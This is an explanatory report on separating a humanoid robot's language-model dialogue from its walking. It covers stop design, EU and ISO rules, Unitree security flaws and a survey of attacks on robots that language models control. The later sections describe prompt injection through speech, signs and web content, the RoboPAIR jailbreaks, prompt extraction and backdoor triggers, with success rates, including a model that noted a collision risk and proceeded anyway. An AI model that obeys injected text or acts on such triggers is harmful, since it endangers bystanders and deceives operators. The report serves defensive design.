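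A biped's emergency stop can work in several ways, but none is good in every emergency. Cutting the power works even if the software has crashed, but the robot drops. Leg motors like those in Disney's character allow a softer stop. If the software sets the constant k_P to zero, the spring-like pull disappears and only the damping remains, so the legs resist movement and fold slowly. The robot still goes down, though, and it can topple sideways before its legs have folded.

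The gentlest option is a controlled stop, in which the robot finishes its step and sits or kneels before switching off its motors. This may take several seconds. It also relies on the battery, the sensors and the locomotion controller, any of which may be the reason somebody pressed the button. A timer can limit this problem by cutting the power after a few seconds, whether or not the robot has finished sitting or kneeling.

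ISO 13850, the general standard for emergency stops on machines, allows either an immediate cut in power or a controlled stop followed by a cut in power. Standing still with the motors on seems the natural way for a biped to stop, but it doesn't qualify as an emergency stop under the standard. It can still be useful as an ordinary stop, which is what an operator will want when releasing the stick.

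*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop to end the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, which could include the robot sitting down. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it treats the device as a backup to other protective measures, not a replacement for them. For a robot that might fall on a child, those other measures include keeping the crowd at a distance.

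### Independence and shared causes

Safety engineers care about independence because it makes backups effective. Suppose a hand controller's steering link and a separate stop button each fail on one outing in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same outing only once in a million outings. But if the steering stick and the stop button are on the same controller, with one battery and one radio, an empty battery disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

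A simple model assumes that a fraction β of failures has a shared cause. If each device fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the chance that both devices fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they were fully independent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a small shared cause can matter more than the quality of either device. For example, the two radio systems in Disney's setup do not protect against an empty battery in the operator's console.

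Under the Machinery Regulation, a self-propelled machine must have a main device that lets the driver slow and stop it. Where safety requires it, the machine must also have an emergency device with a "fully independent and easily accessible" control, in case the main one fails. On a talking robot, a stop button on a separate transmitter would come closer to meeting that second requirement than another button on the same hand controller.

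Separating speech from walking keeps faults in the dialogue software from affecting how the robot moves. It does not add redundancy, because the dialogue system does not back up the movement system. Engineers generally treat any software that can influence a safety function as part of that function, so they have to check it to the same standard. Nobody can check every reply a language model might give, and a provider may replace a hosted model overnight. If the model has no influence on the motors, the developer can leave it out of the safety case for walking and does not have to repeat the tests after every update.

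ISO 13849 is the general standard for the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. It grades these parts from *a* to *e* according to how rarely they fail dangerously, and it requires measures against common-cause failure in redundant designs. These measures include physically separating the signal paths and using different technologies for the two channels. A developer could use the same measures to keep speech from disturbing walking through shared processors and radio bands. The standard does not cover how a biped should keep its balance, and a robot with a highly graded stop circuit could still fall when the circuit cut the power.

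### Standards that stop short of the trade fair

ISO 25785-1, the draft standard that best fits a walking robot, excludes the trade-fair robot for two reasons. It covers only workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. Letting the language model steer would remove the second exclusion but not the first. The draft was still under committee review in mid-2026. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component supplier with a seat in the working group.

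ISO began the project because its existing standards left a gap. According to the proposal, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around. The gap and the draft standard, ISO 25785-1, both concern factories and warehouses. For robots used elsewhere, the draft refers readers to ISO 13482.

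ISO 13482 is therefore the closest match for a robot among visitors. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, a category that fits an entertainer poorly. Its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also includes professional and commercial uses. It covers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. The final draft entered the approval stage in July 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *ISO/FDIS 13482* (2025), and ISO still listed it at that stage about a year later. The public summary does not mention a rule on whether a language model may issue velocity commands.

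### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a robot and its driver

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It does not mention humanoids, but its definition of machinery is broad enough to include them. Its definition of a "driver" includes someone on foot who guides a machine by remote control, so the operator at the trade fair would be a driver.

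Several of the regulation's requirements describe a well-built movement channel. Control devices that can cause dangerous movements must return to neutral when the driver lets go, as a spring-loaded stick does. A remote-controlled machine may respond only to signals from the intended control units. It must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition amounts to a link-loss timeout, whose maximum length the regulation does not set.

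The rule about intended control units comes close to requiring that the language model be excluded from control of walking. If the manufacturer lists only the hand controller, a robot that also walks on a language model's command breaks the rule. But the wording does not stop a manufacturer from listing the language model's software as another control unit. The regulation also requires that connecting a remote device, such as a language-model server, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Exclusion is an easy way to meet this requirement, because a server with no influence over walking cannot make it dangerous.

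A robot that walks without a driver must meet further requirements. Under the regulation, a machine is "autonomous mobile machinery" if it has a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, it must move inside a protected zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor monitor it remotely and stop it. The "walk" function at the trade fair has no obstacle detection, so it would fall well short of these requirements outside a fenced area. Keeping a human driver therefore reduces the owner's risk and the amount of equipment needed.

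Other rules fit a biped badly. A pedestrian-controlled machine may move only while the driver keeps acting on the control. If this rule covers an operator a few metres away, a G1 that steps to recover from a shove breaks it on a literal reading. Without the step, the robot would fall, and the regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall. The regulation gives manufacturers some leeway, because one who cannot meet an objective with current technology must come as close to it as possible. The emergency-stop section does not apply to travel. Walking comes under separate rules on slowing down, braking and stopping, which require safety on every kind of ground and at every speed the manufacturer allows.

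The regulation may not cover some of the robots. It excludes machinery designed for temporary research use in laboratories and specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, which might include a character built for a Disney park. Robots that were lawfully on the market under the old directive before January 2027 can stay on sale.

The European Union changed how it regulates AI in machinery in July 2026. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will no longer apply directly through the AI Act, the EU's general AI law. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the change because AI performs a growing number of safety-critical functions in machines. The rules concern AI with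 a safety function, so on a robot that separates dialogue from walking, they would be more relevant to a learned walking controller than to the language model.

The digital security requirements are also disputed. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked the Commission to postpone some of them, including the one on connecting remote devices. They argued that the wording was unclear and the technical standards would arrive too late.

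At trade fairs, an exhibitor may show a machine that does not comply with the regulation if a visible sign says that it does not comply and will not be available until it does. The exhibitor must also take adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations. The regulation does not list those measures, so the person holding the controller may have to decide how far to keep the robot from the crowd.

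## How can speech become connected to movement again?

The developer of the trade-fair robot connected its language model to its legs by writing one function. How easily such a connection can be made, on purpose or by accident, depends mainly on where the talking software runs and what it can reach from there. The table ranks five designs from strongest to weakest separation, based on engineering analysis rather than an experiment. The first four are forms of exclusion, and the last is an override.

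| Design | What would let a conversation reach the motors |
|---|---|
| Separate devices with no data link | Somebody connects them by cable or radio |
| Separate computers on one network | A program on the talking computer sends a movement command |
| Separate programs on one computer | One program calls the other, or a flaw in the talking program exposes the whole computer |
| One program with its movement functions disabled | Somebody changes a setting |
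| One program whose movements the operator can override | Nothing has to change, because the connection already exists |

### Separate devices or computers

A phone and a small loudspeaker in a pouch on the robot's back can be both the strongest design and the cheapest. The phone handles the conversation over its own mobile connection and has no cable or radio link to the robot, so nothing the language model generates can reach the motors. However, the robot cannot nod in time with its words.

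This separation ends when somebody connects the two devices, perhaps only to play the voice through the robot's better loudspeaker. An ordinary network connection can carry commands as well as sound.

Some robots contain a second computer for the buyer's own software. Robonomics' engineers used the one in their G1 to run scripts that sent commands over a network connection to the walking software. A chatbot on that computer cannot take processor time away from the walking software. But one short script can connect the chatbot to the legs, because other programs on the same computer can send the same commands.

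The network would be a better barrier if the walking software checked who sent each command. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, several versions of the software for Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot did not check a sender's identity or permissions on the internal message network. A developer can add a firewall that lets the robot's position through to the chatbot, which noninterference allows, and blocks everything in the other direction. A single wrong firewall rule could still let the chatbot's messages reach the walking software.

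### Talking and walking on the same computer

Unitree's software for the G1 runs voice, chat and walking as separate programs on one computer, and one master program starts them all. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took a G1 apart and mapped the software running inside it. In his measurements, the main walking program kept about one and a half processor cores busy, while the voice program used 1.15 gigabytes of memory, more than eight times as much as the walking program. The two programs share a processor and memory, but these figures do not show that talking ever slowed the robot's walking.

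An operating system normally stops one program from changing another's memory, but it lets programs exchange messages, so one new function can still connect speech to walking. A flaw in the talking program could also connect them if it let someone take control of the whole computer, because the operating system would then no longer keep the programs apart.

### OpenMind's robot dog

OpenMind, which provided the software for the Unitree R1 in Manhattan, publishes instructions for running its OM1 program on a Go2 robot dog. In the basic configuration, the robot observes its surroundings, listens and speaks, but "there is no AI-controlled movement". In the full-autonomy configuration, it still listens and speaks, and a group of language models also decides where it goes. A third configuration maps buildings and has no speech.

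The autonomous mode has more protection than the "walk" function at the trade fair. According to OpenMind's *Hardware needs*, the software uses data from a lidar scanner on the robot's head to describe nearby objects to the language models in ordinary sentences. The program that carries out the models' movement commands also uses the lidar to check that the path is clear before and during each movement.

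The commands that start the basic and autonomous modes differ by one word. Someone who demonstrates the autonomous mode in the morning and restarts the robot with the same command for an afternoon audience has removed the separation between dialogue and walking without changing any code. The mistake may not be visible while the robot stands and talks.

Some ways of disabling movement are safer than others. Deleting "walk" from the prompt only hides the function from the language model. If the code that runs tool calls still accepts "walk", the model can start it by generating the name, which is easy to guess. It is safer to remove the function itself, or at least to block it in that code.

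According to OpenMind's instructions, a person can also steer the dog with an Xbox controller whatever the other settings, and the controller's inputs override any physical actions the AI generates. In the basic mode, the AI generates no physical actions. A photograph of an operator holding a controller therefore cannot show whether a robot's AI is excluded from movement or can move the robot until a person overrides it.

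### An override depends on noticing

Suppose the trade-fair robot has an override. A visitor asks about coffee, and the language model calls "walk" while the operator is talking to somebody else. The stick is in neutral, so no steering input overrides the call. The robot may finish a two-second walk before the operator looks round. Under exclusion, the same reply cannot start a step, even when the operator isn't watching.

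The operator also has to recognise the movement as a mistake. This is hard on a robot that often walks by itself, because a wrong step looks like any other at first. If the model starts *n* unwanted movements in a season and the operator stops a fraction *q* of them in time, the number that get through is

n(1 − q)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40 unwanted movements and the operator catches 95 per cent of them, so two get through. Training the operator can raise *q*, but exclusion makes *n* zero, so none get through whatever the value of *q*.

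Even an operator who reacts in time may do the wrong thing. When only a person steers the robot, letting go of the stick normally stops it. With an override, the result depends on how the software treats a centered stick. If it counts as a command to stand still, the robot stops, but the model can never make the robot walk while the controller is on. If it counts as no input, letting go returns control to the model, and the operator would have to steer against the unwanted movement or press a separate stop button.

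An override also works only if every command passes through the software that ranks them. *Unitree G1*, a robotics wiki page, warns that a program can apparently send commands directly to a G1's joints while the normal walking controller is active. The robot may then try to follow both sets of commands and move unsafely. The page recommends a gate that lets through only one kind of command at a time. Without such a gate, a language model that can run its own code might bypass the ranking that puts the operator's commands first.

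A human override can still be useful on a robot that has to navigate by itself, because a person can correct the model's mistakes.

### Waves, dances and other extras

Letting a language model make a robot wave can also give it access to walking. In MYBOTSHOP's package, the service that makes a G1 wave also accepts walking speeds. A developer might connect the chatbot to this service to make the robot livelier, but then only the code between them limits the model to waving. That code should contain a fixed list of permitted gestures and reject everything else.

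Dances are riskier because they usually involve the legs, and on Disney's two-legged character the operator's sticks do not work during a dance. If a language model could start such a dance by tool call, the operator would have less control than with an ordinary override, and a visitor could stop the operator from steering by asking for a song. The developer could instead let the model suggest a dance on the operator's screen and have the operator start it.

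The manufacturer's own assistant may also connect speech to movement. Mayoral-Vilches found that Unitree's voice and chat programs run continuously on the G1. Installing a new chatbot does not necessarily switch them off, so both systems may process the same visitor's speech. If the built-in assistant accepts spoken movement commands, the robot could walk when a visitor says "come here", even though the new chatbot has no connection to the legs. The owner has to find out which commands the assistant accepts, switch it off, and check again after every software update.

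Add-ons can go further by letting the robot act on typed messages. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets language models carry out tasks on a computer. Humanoid Guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot*, which credits a blog post as its source, describes an OpenClaw "skill" for the G1. A user types "forward 1m" or "turn left 45" in a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and the robot makes that movement. The robot can also send camera images back to the chat, and an optional navigation program adds route planning and obstacle avoidance.

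The skill lets a language model make the robot walk. Its commands arrive as typed messages, so it does not connect the robot's microphone to its legs. But if the developer uses the same model to answer visitors, or copies their transcribed questions into the same chat, what a visitor says can make the robot move. This can happen even if the person who installed the skill only wanted a convenient way to move the robot around the office.

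### How an arm gesture can end in a step

Even if the developer limits the model to arm gestures and the legs take velocity commands only from the operator, the arms can still hit somebody. If an arm swings at half a turn per second, a hand half a metre from the shoulder moves at about 1.6 metres per second, five times the speed of the walk in MYBOTSHOP's example. Visitors stand within reach because they are talking to the robot. On a robot as short as the G1, a wave can bring the hand level with a child's face.

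The gesture also disturbs the robot's balance. A robot can stand without stepping only while the point where the floor effectively pushes back stays under its feet. When an arm swings forward and stops, this point moves forward by roughly

(m/M) × (x + ha/g)

where *m* is the mass of the arm, *M* the mass of the whole robot, *x* the distance the arm's centre of mass has moved forward, *h* its height above the floor, *a* its deceleration and *g* the acceleration of gravity. The *x* term accounts for the arm's weight being further forward, and the other for the pull on the body as the arm stops.

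If a 35-kilogram robot moves a 3-kilogram arm 0.3 metres forward at a height of 1 metre, and the arm slows at 5 metres per second squared, the point moves by about 7 centimetres. If both arms swing forward in welcome, it moves by about 14 centimetres, which may take it past the robot's toes. The robot then has to lean back or take a step. This simple estimate treats the rest of the body as rigid. A good controller would compensate early, but it has less room to do so if a visitor is leaning on the robot.

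The locomotion controller may respond to a gesture by making the robot step, as it would after a shove. The language model has then caused a step without sending the legs a command. The developer can reduce this risk by making gestures slower and smaller, and by blocking them while the robot is walking.

### Gestures generated from speech

With tool calls, a developer can at least list the permitted gestures and count how often the model uses them. Co-speech gestures (arm, head or body movements that accompany speech) are harder to limit because software generates new ones for each sentence.

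*RoboGesture* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the G1. The robot company Galbot developed the system with Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. A language model writes the reply, and a speech synthesiser turns it into sound. One neural network extracts the rhythm and meaning of the sound. Another generates the matching movement, one second at a time, for 17 joints in the torso and arms and 24 in the hands. The training material includes more than 300 types of gesture. Many of them begin 0.4 seconds before the word they accompany, as people's gestures often do.

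Any reply from this robot's language model can move its arms without a tool call. The system does not control the legs, so a developer could combine it with an operator who controls the walking. Speech would still affect the robot's balance by moving its arms and torso.

Generated gestures sometimes make the robot hit itself. Wang and colleagues therefore pass each movement through a predictive safety filter, which calculates a similar movement that is smooth, stays within speed limits and keeps the robot's parts from colliding. The filter takes 5.6 milliseconds per frame, fast enough for a robot that receives 30 frames a second. It cut the share of frames with a self-collision from 4.16% to 0.13%, or from about 75 frames a minute to about two.

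The lower figure, 0.13%, comes from a test set that the team compiled from 1,000 speech videos. On BEAT, an older collection of motion-capture recordings, the system's rate was 0.88%, about the same as the 0.85% of the best earlier system in the comparison. The filter clearly helps, but the rate won't necessarily be as low as 0.13% for every kind of speech.

Self-collision also does not include contact with people. A gesture that hits a visitor in the face counts as collision-free if the robot's arm stays clear of the robot's own body. Keeping the hand away from the chest could even push the hand outwards, towards visitors. None of the modules Wang and colleagues describe detects nearby people, and they report no measure of contact with people.

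*GestAdapt* (2026) addresses part of this problem by giving the gesture generator a box-shaped workspace as an additional input. A generator with no information about its surroundings may produce arm movements that are too broad for the space. With this input, the humanoid Reachy 2 can gesture freely in an empty room but keeps its gestures within a smaller box at a table.

A box close to the trade-fair robot's chest would keep its hands away from most visitors. But the box is an input to a learned model, and the model may not always keep the hands inside it, so a fixed limit on the joints would be a useful backup. Somebody also has to choose the right box, and a child could still walk into even a well-chosen one.

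*Semantic Co-Speech Gesture Synthesis and Real-Time Control for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, 2025) connects speech to the legs as well. The system, built for the G1, generates movements for 29 joints, including the hips, knees and ankles, along with the position and velocity of the whole body. A language model helps choose gestures that fit the words. A second learned program then makes the robot follow these movements while keeping its balance.

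Zhang reports that the physical robot stayed upright while it gestured, but not how many trials it completed or whether anyone pushed it. The design matters more for separation than this result, because the leg commands depend directly on what the robot says. The system therefore violates noninterference even if nobody ever asks the robot to walk. A developer who installs it to get livelier hand gestures also gives up exclusion.

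### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

The designs above work only if nobody tampers with the software. Security researchers examined Unitree's robots closely in 2025 and 2026, partly because they are affordable and easy to buy. Their findings are a reason not to rely on software alone to keep speech and movement separate.

The most relevant flaw was in the G1's own chat service. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme exploited this flaw to gain full control of the robot's computer. The attack did not require the chat service to have a movement function. Laflamme warned that an intruder with such control could tamper with the movement software and disable collision detection. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the education edition of the G1 as affected up to version 1.5.2 of its built-in software (*CVE-2026-76639*,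 2026).

An attacker needed access to the robot's network to use that flaw, so the flaw does not show that a visitor could have taken over the robot by talking to it. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao came closer to showing this in research they presented at a Chaos Computer Club congress in 2025. They gained full control of Unitree robots by giving hostile instructions to the built-in AI agent. An agent that answers questions can therefore give attackers a route to the motors that its developer never intended.

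Qu, Xu and Xiao also unlocked movements that Unitree's software blocks on consumer versions of the G1. If Edward Warchocki is a basic G1, it is less reassuring that its language model has no ordinary route to the motors, because the restriction is software that somebody can remove.

Other attacks bypass the dialogue channel. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of several Unitree models, including the G1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), one infected robot could also infect others nearby. Keeping the language model out of walking control does not prevent this, because the attacker can command the robot directly.

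Software updates are another weak point. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw that could let someone alter an update that the robot would accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products in late February 2026. An altered update can replace either program, even if the developer separated them carefully.

Even without an intruder, an owner may not know every connection the robot makes. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. A developer who wants to prove that speech is not connected to movement has to account for all of the robot's network traffic, including transmissions like these that do not connect the two. Mayoral-Vilches et al. also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial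 robotics, so other manufacturers' robots may be no better.

Unitree's handling of security reports has improved. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. After they published the flaw, Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Laflamme, who dealt with the company in 2026, described its cooperation as close to ideal. Unitree paid him $5,000 and corrected a fault in its online service that had let one customer obtain the security key for another customer's robot.

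The fixes on the robots themselves are less certain. On 28 August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* reported that it could not confirm a software version that blocked either of Laflamme's attacks. ("Root RCE" means that an attacker can run any program on the robot remotely.) Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* relays a Tech Times report that independent researchers had not documented a public fix for the 2025 Bluetooth flaw either. This information is third-hand, and a fix may exist that nobody has tested publicly.

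Software separation is still useful against accidents. A language model may describe a coffee stand that doesn't exist, but it is very unlikely to take over the robot's operating system by chance. Protection against an intruder must not depend on the same computer. One option is a stop button whose receiver directly cuts power to the motors. The robot would fall, but an intruder could not block the stop by changing the walking software.

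In IEEE Spectrum's article, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. But dialogue from a language model on a remote server needs an internet connection. The phone in the pouch can use its own mobile connection for this while the robot stays offline.

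## What can prompt injection do if the language model cannot steer?

With the phone in the pouch and the robot offline, a visitor at the trade fair cannot reach the motors through the language model, but she can still try to take over the conversation. *Prompt injection* is input from the surroundings that a language model treats as an instruction although its developer did not intend it as one. Models are prone to it because the character description, the conversation so far and the visitor's question all arrive in one prompt, and a model does not reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

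Under exclusion, a hostile conversation can no more send commands to the motors than a friendly one, so somebody who fully controls the model's replies controls only a loudspeaker. That can still do harm, because visitors and the operator listen to it. (If the model can also start gestures or other tool calls, an injection can have physical effects again.)

### How outside content gets into the prompt

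*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, which alters a robot's instructions before they reach the model, from indirect injection, which places text in the surroundings for the robot to read. The distinction is less clear for a talking robot, because a stranger's speech is its normal input. The table lists five routes for injection, based on how dialogue channels work rather than on an experiment.

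| Route | Who can use it | Which replies it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Anyone near the microphones | The next reply, and later ones until the software clears the conversation history |
| Played audio | Anyone with a phone, or with access to the hall's loudspeakers | The same replies as speech, even if nobody seems to be talking to the robot |
| Text seen by a camera | Anyone who can put up a notice or wear a printed shirt | Replies while the text is in view, and later ones if a description stays in the history |
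| Web results | Anyone who can edit a page that the robot's search finds | Answers that use the page, on every robot that finds it |
| Stored memories | Anyone whose conversation the robot saves | Replies to other people, perhaps weeks later |

The easiest way to inject a prompt is to speak to the robot. The effects are limited if only the person who manipulated the robot hears the reply, but they can reach other people through the conversation history. If a visitor convinces the robot that the coffee stand has closed, the robot may tell the next visitor the same thing, because the software sends the earlier exchange to the language model along with her question.

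A transcript does not record whether the words came from a person or a loudspeaker. Some models process sound directly, so there may be no transcript to check. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which instructions embedded in images and audio bypassed defences that examined only text.

The camera can carry a prompt injection only if its images, or text extracted from them, reach the language model. Anything legible in the hall can then become part of the prompt. *Extended to Reality* (2026) tested text on physical objects in 216 images of real places. The attack was least effective outdoors on average, but it still steered the model's answer in 43% to 50% of cases there.

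Web results and stored memories let an attacker act from a distance or in advance. The robot Edward Warchocki, for example, stores its memories in a database and may also search the web. If it shared that database with MERA Robotics' other robots, a conversation with one robot could change what the others say.

### What an attacker can make the robot say

The experiment closest to this situation used smart glasses. The language model in such glasses, like the trade-fair robot's, can only answer, and a person decides what to do with the answer. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed text in real indoor scenes, took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses and tested 12 models on them. The table shows, for six of those models, how often the text produced the answer the researchers wanted.

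| Model | Says a path with a hazard is safe | Gives the wrong exit direction | Describes a person negatively | Uses a toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 23% | 77% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 54% | 92% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 69% | 27% |

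Nearly all these rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from about 26 photographs, and small differences between them mean little. The paper's abstract gives 60% as the highest rate in real settings, which does not match the 100% rates in its detailed results. The large differences between models are more informative than any single rate.

Newer or larger models aren't necessarily safer. Gemini 3 Flash never gave the false all-clear that its predecessor gave in 88% of cases, but it sent people the wrong way more than twice as often. The largest Qwen model was the easiest to mislead. Companies have since released newer models, so these results are weak evidence about the model a developer might choose today.

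Abuse is the least dangerous of the possible harms, but it is worse from a robot than from glasses because a humanoid would say a negative description to the person's face in front of a crowd, rather than to a wearer. False statements can be subtler. A robot that advertises drinks could tell children that a sponsor's product contains something harmful, and many would believe it.

The model can also reveal anything in its prompt. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, got a Unitree Go2 robot dog to disclose its complete hidden prompt in conversation. The prompt was in Chinese and included a list of the functions the model could call and an instruction to behave "coquettishly".

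Leaking personal details is more serious than leaking stage directions, which is embarrassing at worst. Khan and colleagues' software can add a recognised speaker's name and role to the prompt. At the hearing clinic, if the conversation history still contains the last patient's name and question, the next visitor may be able to make the robot reveal both.

A robot that searches the web sends its search terms to another computer, so speech is not its only output. Tangermann's *Researchers Find It's Shockingly Easy to Cause AI to Lose Its Mind* mentions an attack in which invisible commands on web pages extracted users' data. A similar attack on a robot might leak personal details without the robot speaking, so the operator would not notice anything wrong.

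A language model can give dangerous advice even without a robot. *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes a model that summarised radiology reports. Researchers had planted a hidden trigger during its training. When the trigger appeared, the model wrongly said in 78% to 81% of cases that the patient needed no treatment. Visitors at a trade fair may ask a robot about allergens in the food or the way to the emergency exit, and a wrong answer could also harm them.

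Finally, an injection can make the robot persuade people to do things that its software cannot do. The robot might invite a child to come close enough to pull its arm, or mislead the operator. If it announces that its battery is on fire, the operator might cut the power, and the 35-kilogram robot could fall on someone nearby. Operators should therefore check battery and motor readings on a display that the language model cannot change, rather than rely on what the robot says about its own condition.

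### A path that is not clear

A woman pushing a wheelchair asks the trade-fair robot whether the way to the coffee stand is clear. The stand is past a flight of stairs leading down, but somebody has put up a notice near the stairs that describes the route as step-free. This version of the robot sends camera images to its language model, and those images can include the notice.

The software sends the model the woman's question and an image that shows both the notice and the stairs. The model gives more weight to the notice, and the loudspeaker plays its friendly reply that the path is clear. She walks on, watching her passenger instead of the floor, and the front wheels go over the top step.

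The operator's stick is in neutral, and the leg motors receive the same commands they would have received if she had asked a different question, so noninterference holds throughout. An emergency stop would not have helped, because the robot was already standing still. The movement channel's records would show nothing unusual, so an investigator would need the conversation and the camera image to find the cause.

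The announcement could also mislead the operator. If a pillar blocks his view and he hears that the path is clear, he may push the stick and walk the robot into a pushchair. The velocity command would come from him, but he would not have given it without the false statement.

The probability that the notice leads to an injury is a product of four factors:

P(text in view) × P(false reply, given the text) × P(somebody acts on it) × P(injury, given the action)

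Li and colleagues measured only the second. The third is probably small for a visitor who can see the stairs, but it may be close to 1 for a blind visitor who has no other source of information. The model can also describe a dangerous path as clear without any injection, so protection against attackers does not make its advice reliable.

### Experiments on robots that a language model controls

Many of the published attacks target robots whose language models do control movement. Using a program called RoboPAIR, Robey and colleagues obtained harmful actions or plans in all 35 attempts on each of three systems: the Go2, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot, and Nvidia's Dolphins, a self-driving model tested on video clips. Plain requests for the same things succeeded in three, one and five of 35 attempts, respectively. On the Go2, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot physically carried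 out the action. The researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance.

These were *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Later experiments placed instructions in the robot's surroundings, which is closer to what a stranger could do at a trade fair. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to make GPT-4o choose to drive a robotic vehicle into an obstacle. It made that choice in 88% or 93% of cases, depending on the sign's position, compared with 4% without a sign. One of the model's explanations included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by an instruction to proceed. In the same study, a false safety sign diverted a simulated drone to a dangerous roof in 92% of runs.

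Samarakoon and colleagues ran 5,670 trials with photographs of a robot arm's workspace, without running the arm's motors. Printed notes redirected the plans of GPT-4o in 27.0% of attack trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Some types of note never worked, while the most effective type succeeded in up to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so an operator who could see those explanations might have caught the problem.

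In October 2026, the news covered an attack that requires much more access. Researchers at Binghamton University made a fruit-slicing robot cut a model of a human hand by planting secret trigger words in the part of the system that adapts a language model to the robot's tasks (DeGeurin, 2026, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*). *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the triggers worked in 97.3% to 100% of cases in planning tests on seven open models. The test on a real robot arm, with a toy knife, was a demonstration and does not provide a success rate.

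A passer-by cannot plant such a trigger, but one who knew the word could say it to the robot. An outsider may be able to influence a model's training, however. Tangermann reports a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models output gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. That trigger would make a speech-only robot talk nonsense. The Binghamton trigger could do little on such a robot, because its language model does not plan movements.

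### What the success rates mean for a robot that only talks

The results strongly support excluding the language model from steering, because anyone who manipulated the Go2's model also gained control of its legs. Exclusion prevents this however often attacks on the model succeed. It also works against future attacks, whereas testing a model's resistance cannot guarantee protection against them.

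But most of these experiments counted actions or plans, so their success rates do not show how often somebody could make a speech-only robot say something harmful. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of such attacks, notes that a model may refuse a command in words and still generate the harmful action. That counts as a successful attack on a robot that moves, but the audience of a speech-only robot would hear only the refusal.

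Companies train models to refuse requests for abusive or dangerous text, but an instruction to walk forward one metre looks harmless unless somebody is standing in the way. An attacker may therefore find it easier to get dangerous movements from a model than slurs. A false statement that a path is clear also looks harmless as text, so this training may do little to prevent it.

Success rates also depend on the test conditions. *When Prompts Control Robots* fed its hostile text straight to the model and calls its success rates an upper bound, because a real camera would misread some of the words. In Li and colleagues' photographs, the rate for GPT-4o fell from 26% at 1 metre to zero at 2.5 metres. A busy hall adds noise, bad angles and people who block the view. But an attacker at a trade fair can keep trying all afternoon, while most experiments allow a fixed number of attempts.

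### Protecting the conversation

The most reliable defence is to keep private data out of the prompt, because a model cannot reveal data it never receives. The trade-fair robot needs a floor plan and an events programme, which are both public, but it doesn't need visitors' names. If a robot has to look up personal records, as at a clinic, ordinary software rather than the language model should check the person's identity and fetch only that person's record.

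Limiting the robot's memory is almost as simple. If the software clears the history after each visitor, a spoken injection lasts only as long as the conversation. Long-term memory is safer if only the owner can add to it. With these limits, the robot will not recognise a child who returns in the afternoon to tell it about her day, and such recognition is part of the appeal of a character like Edward.

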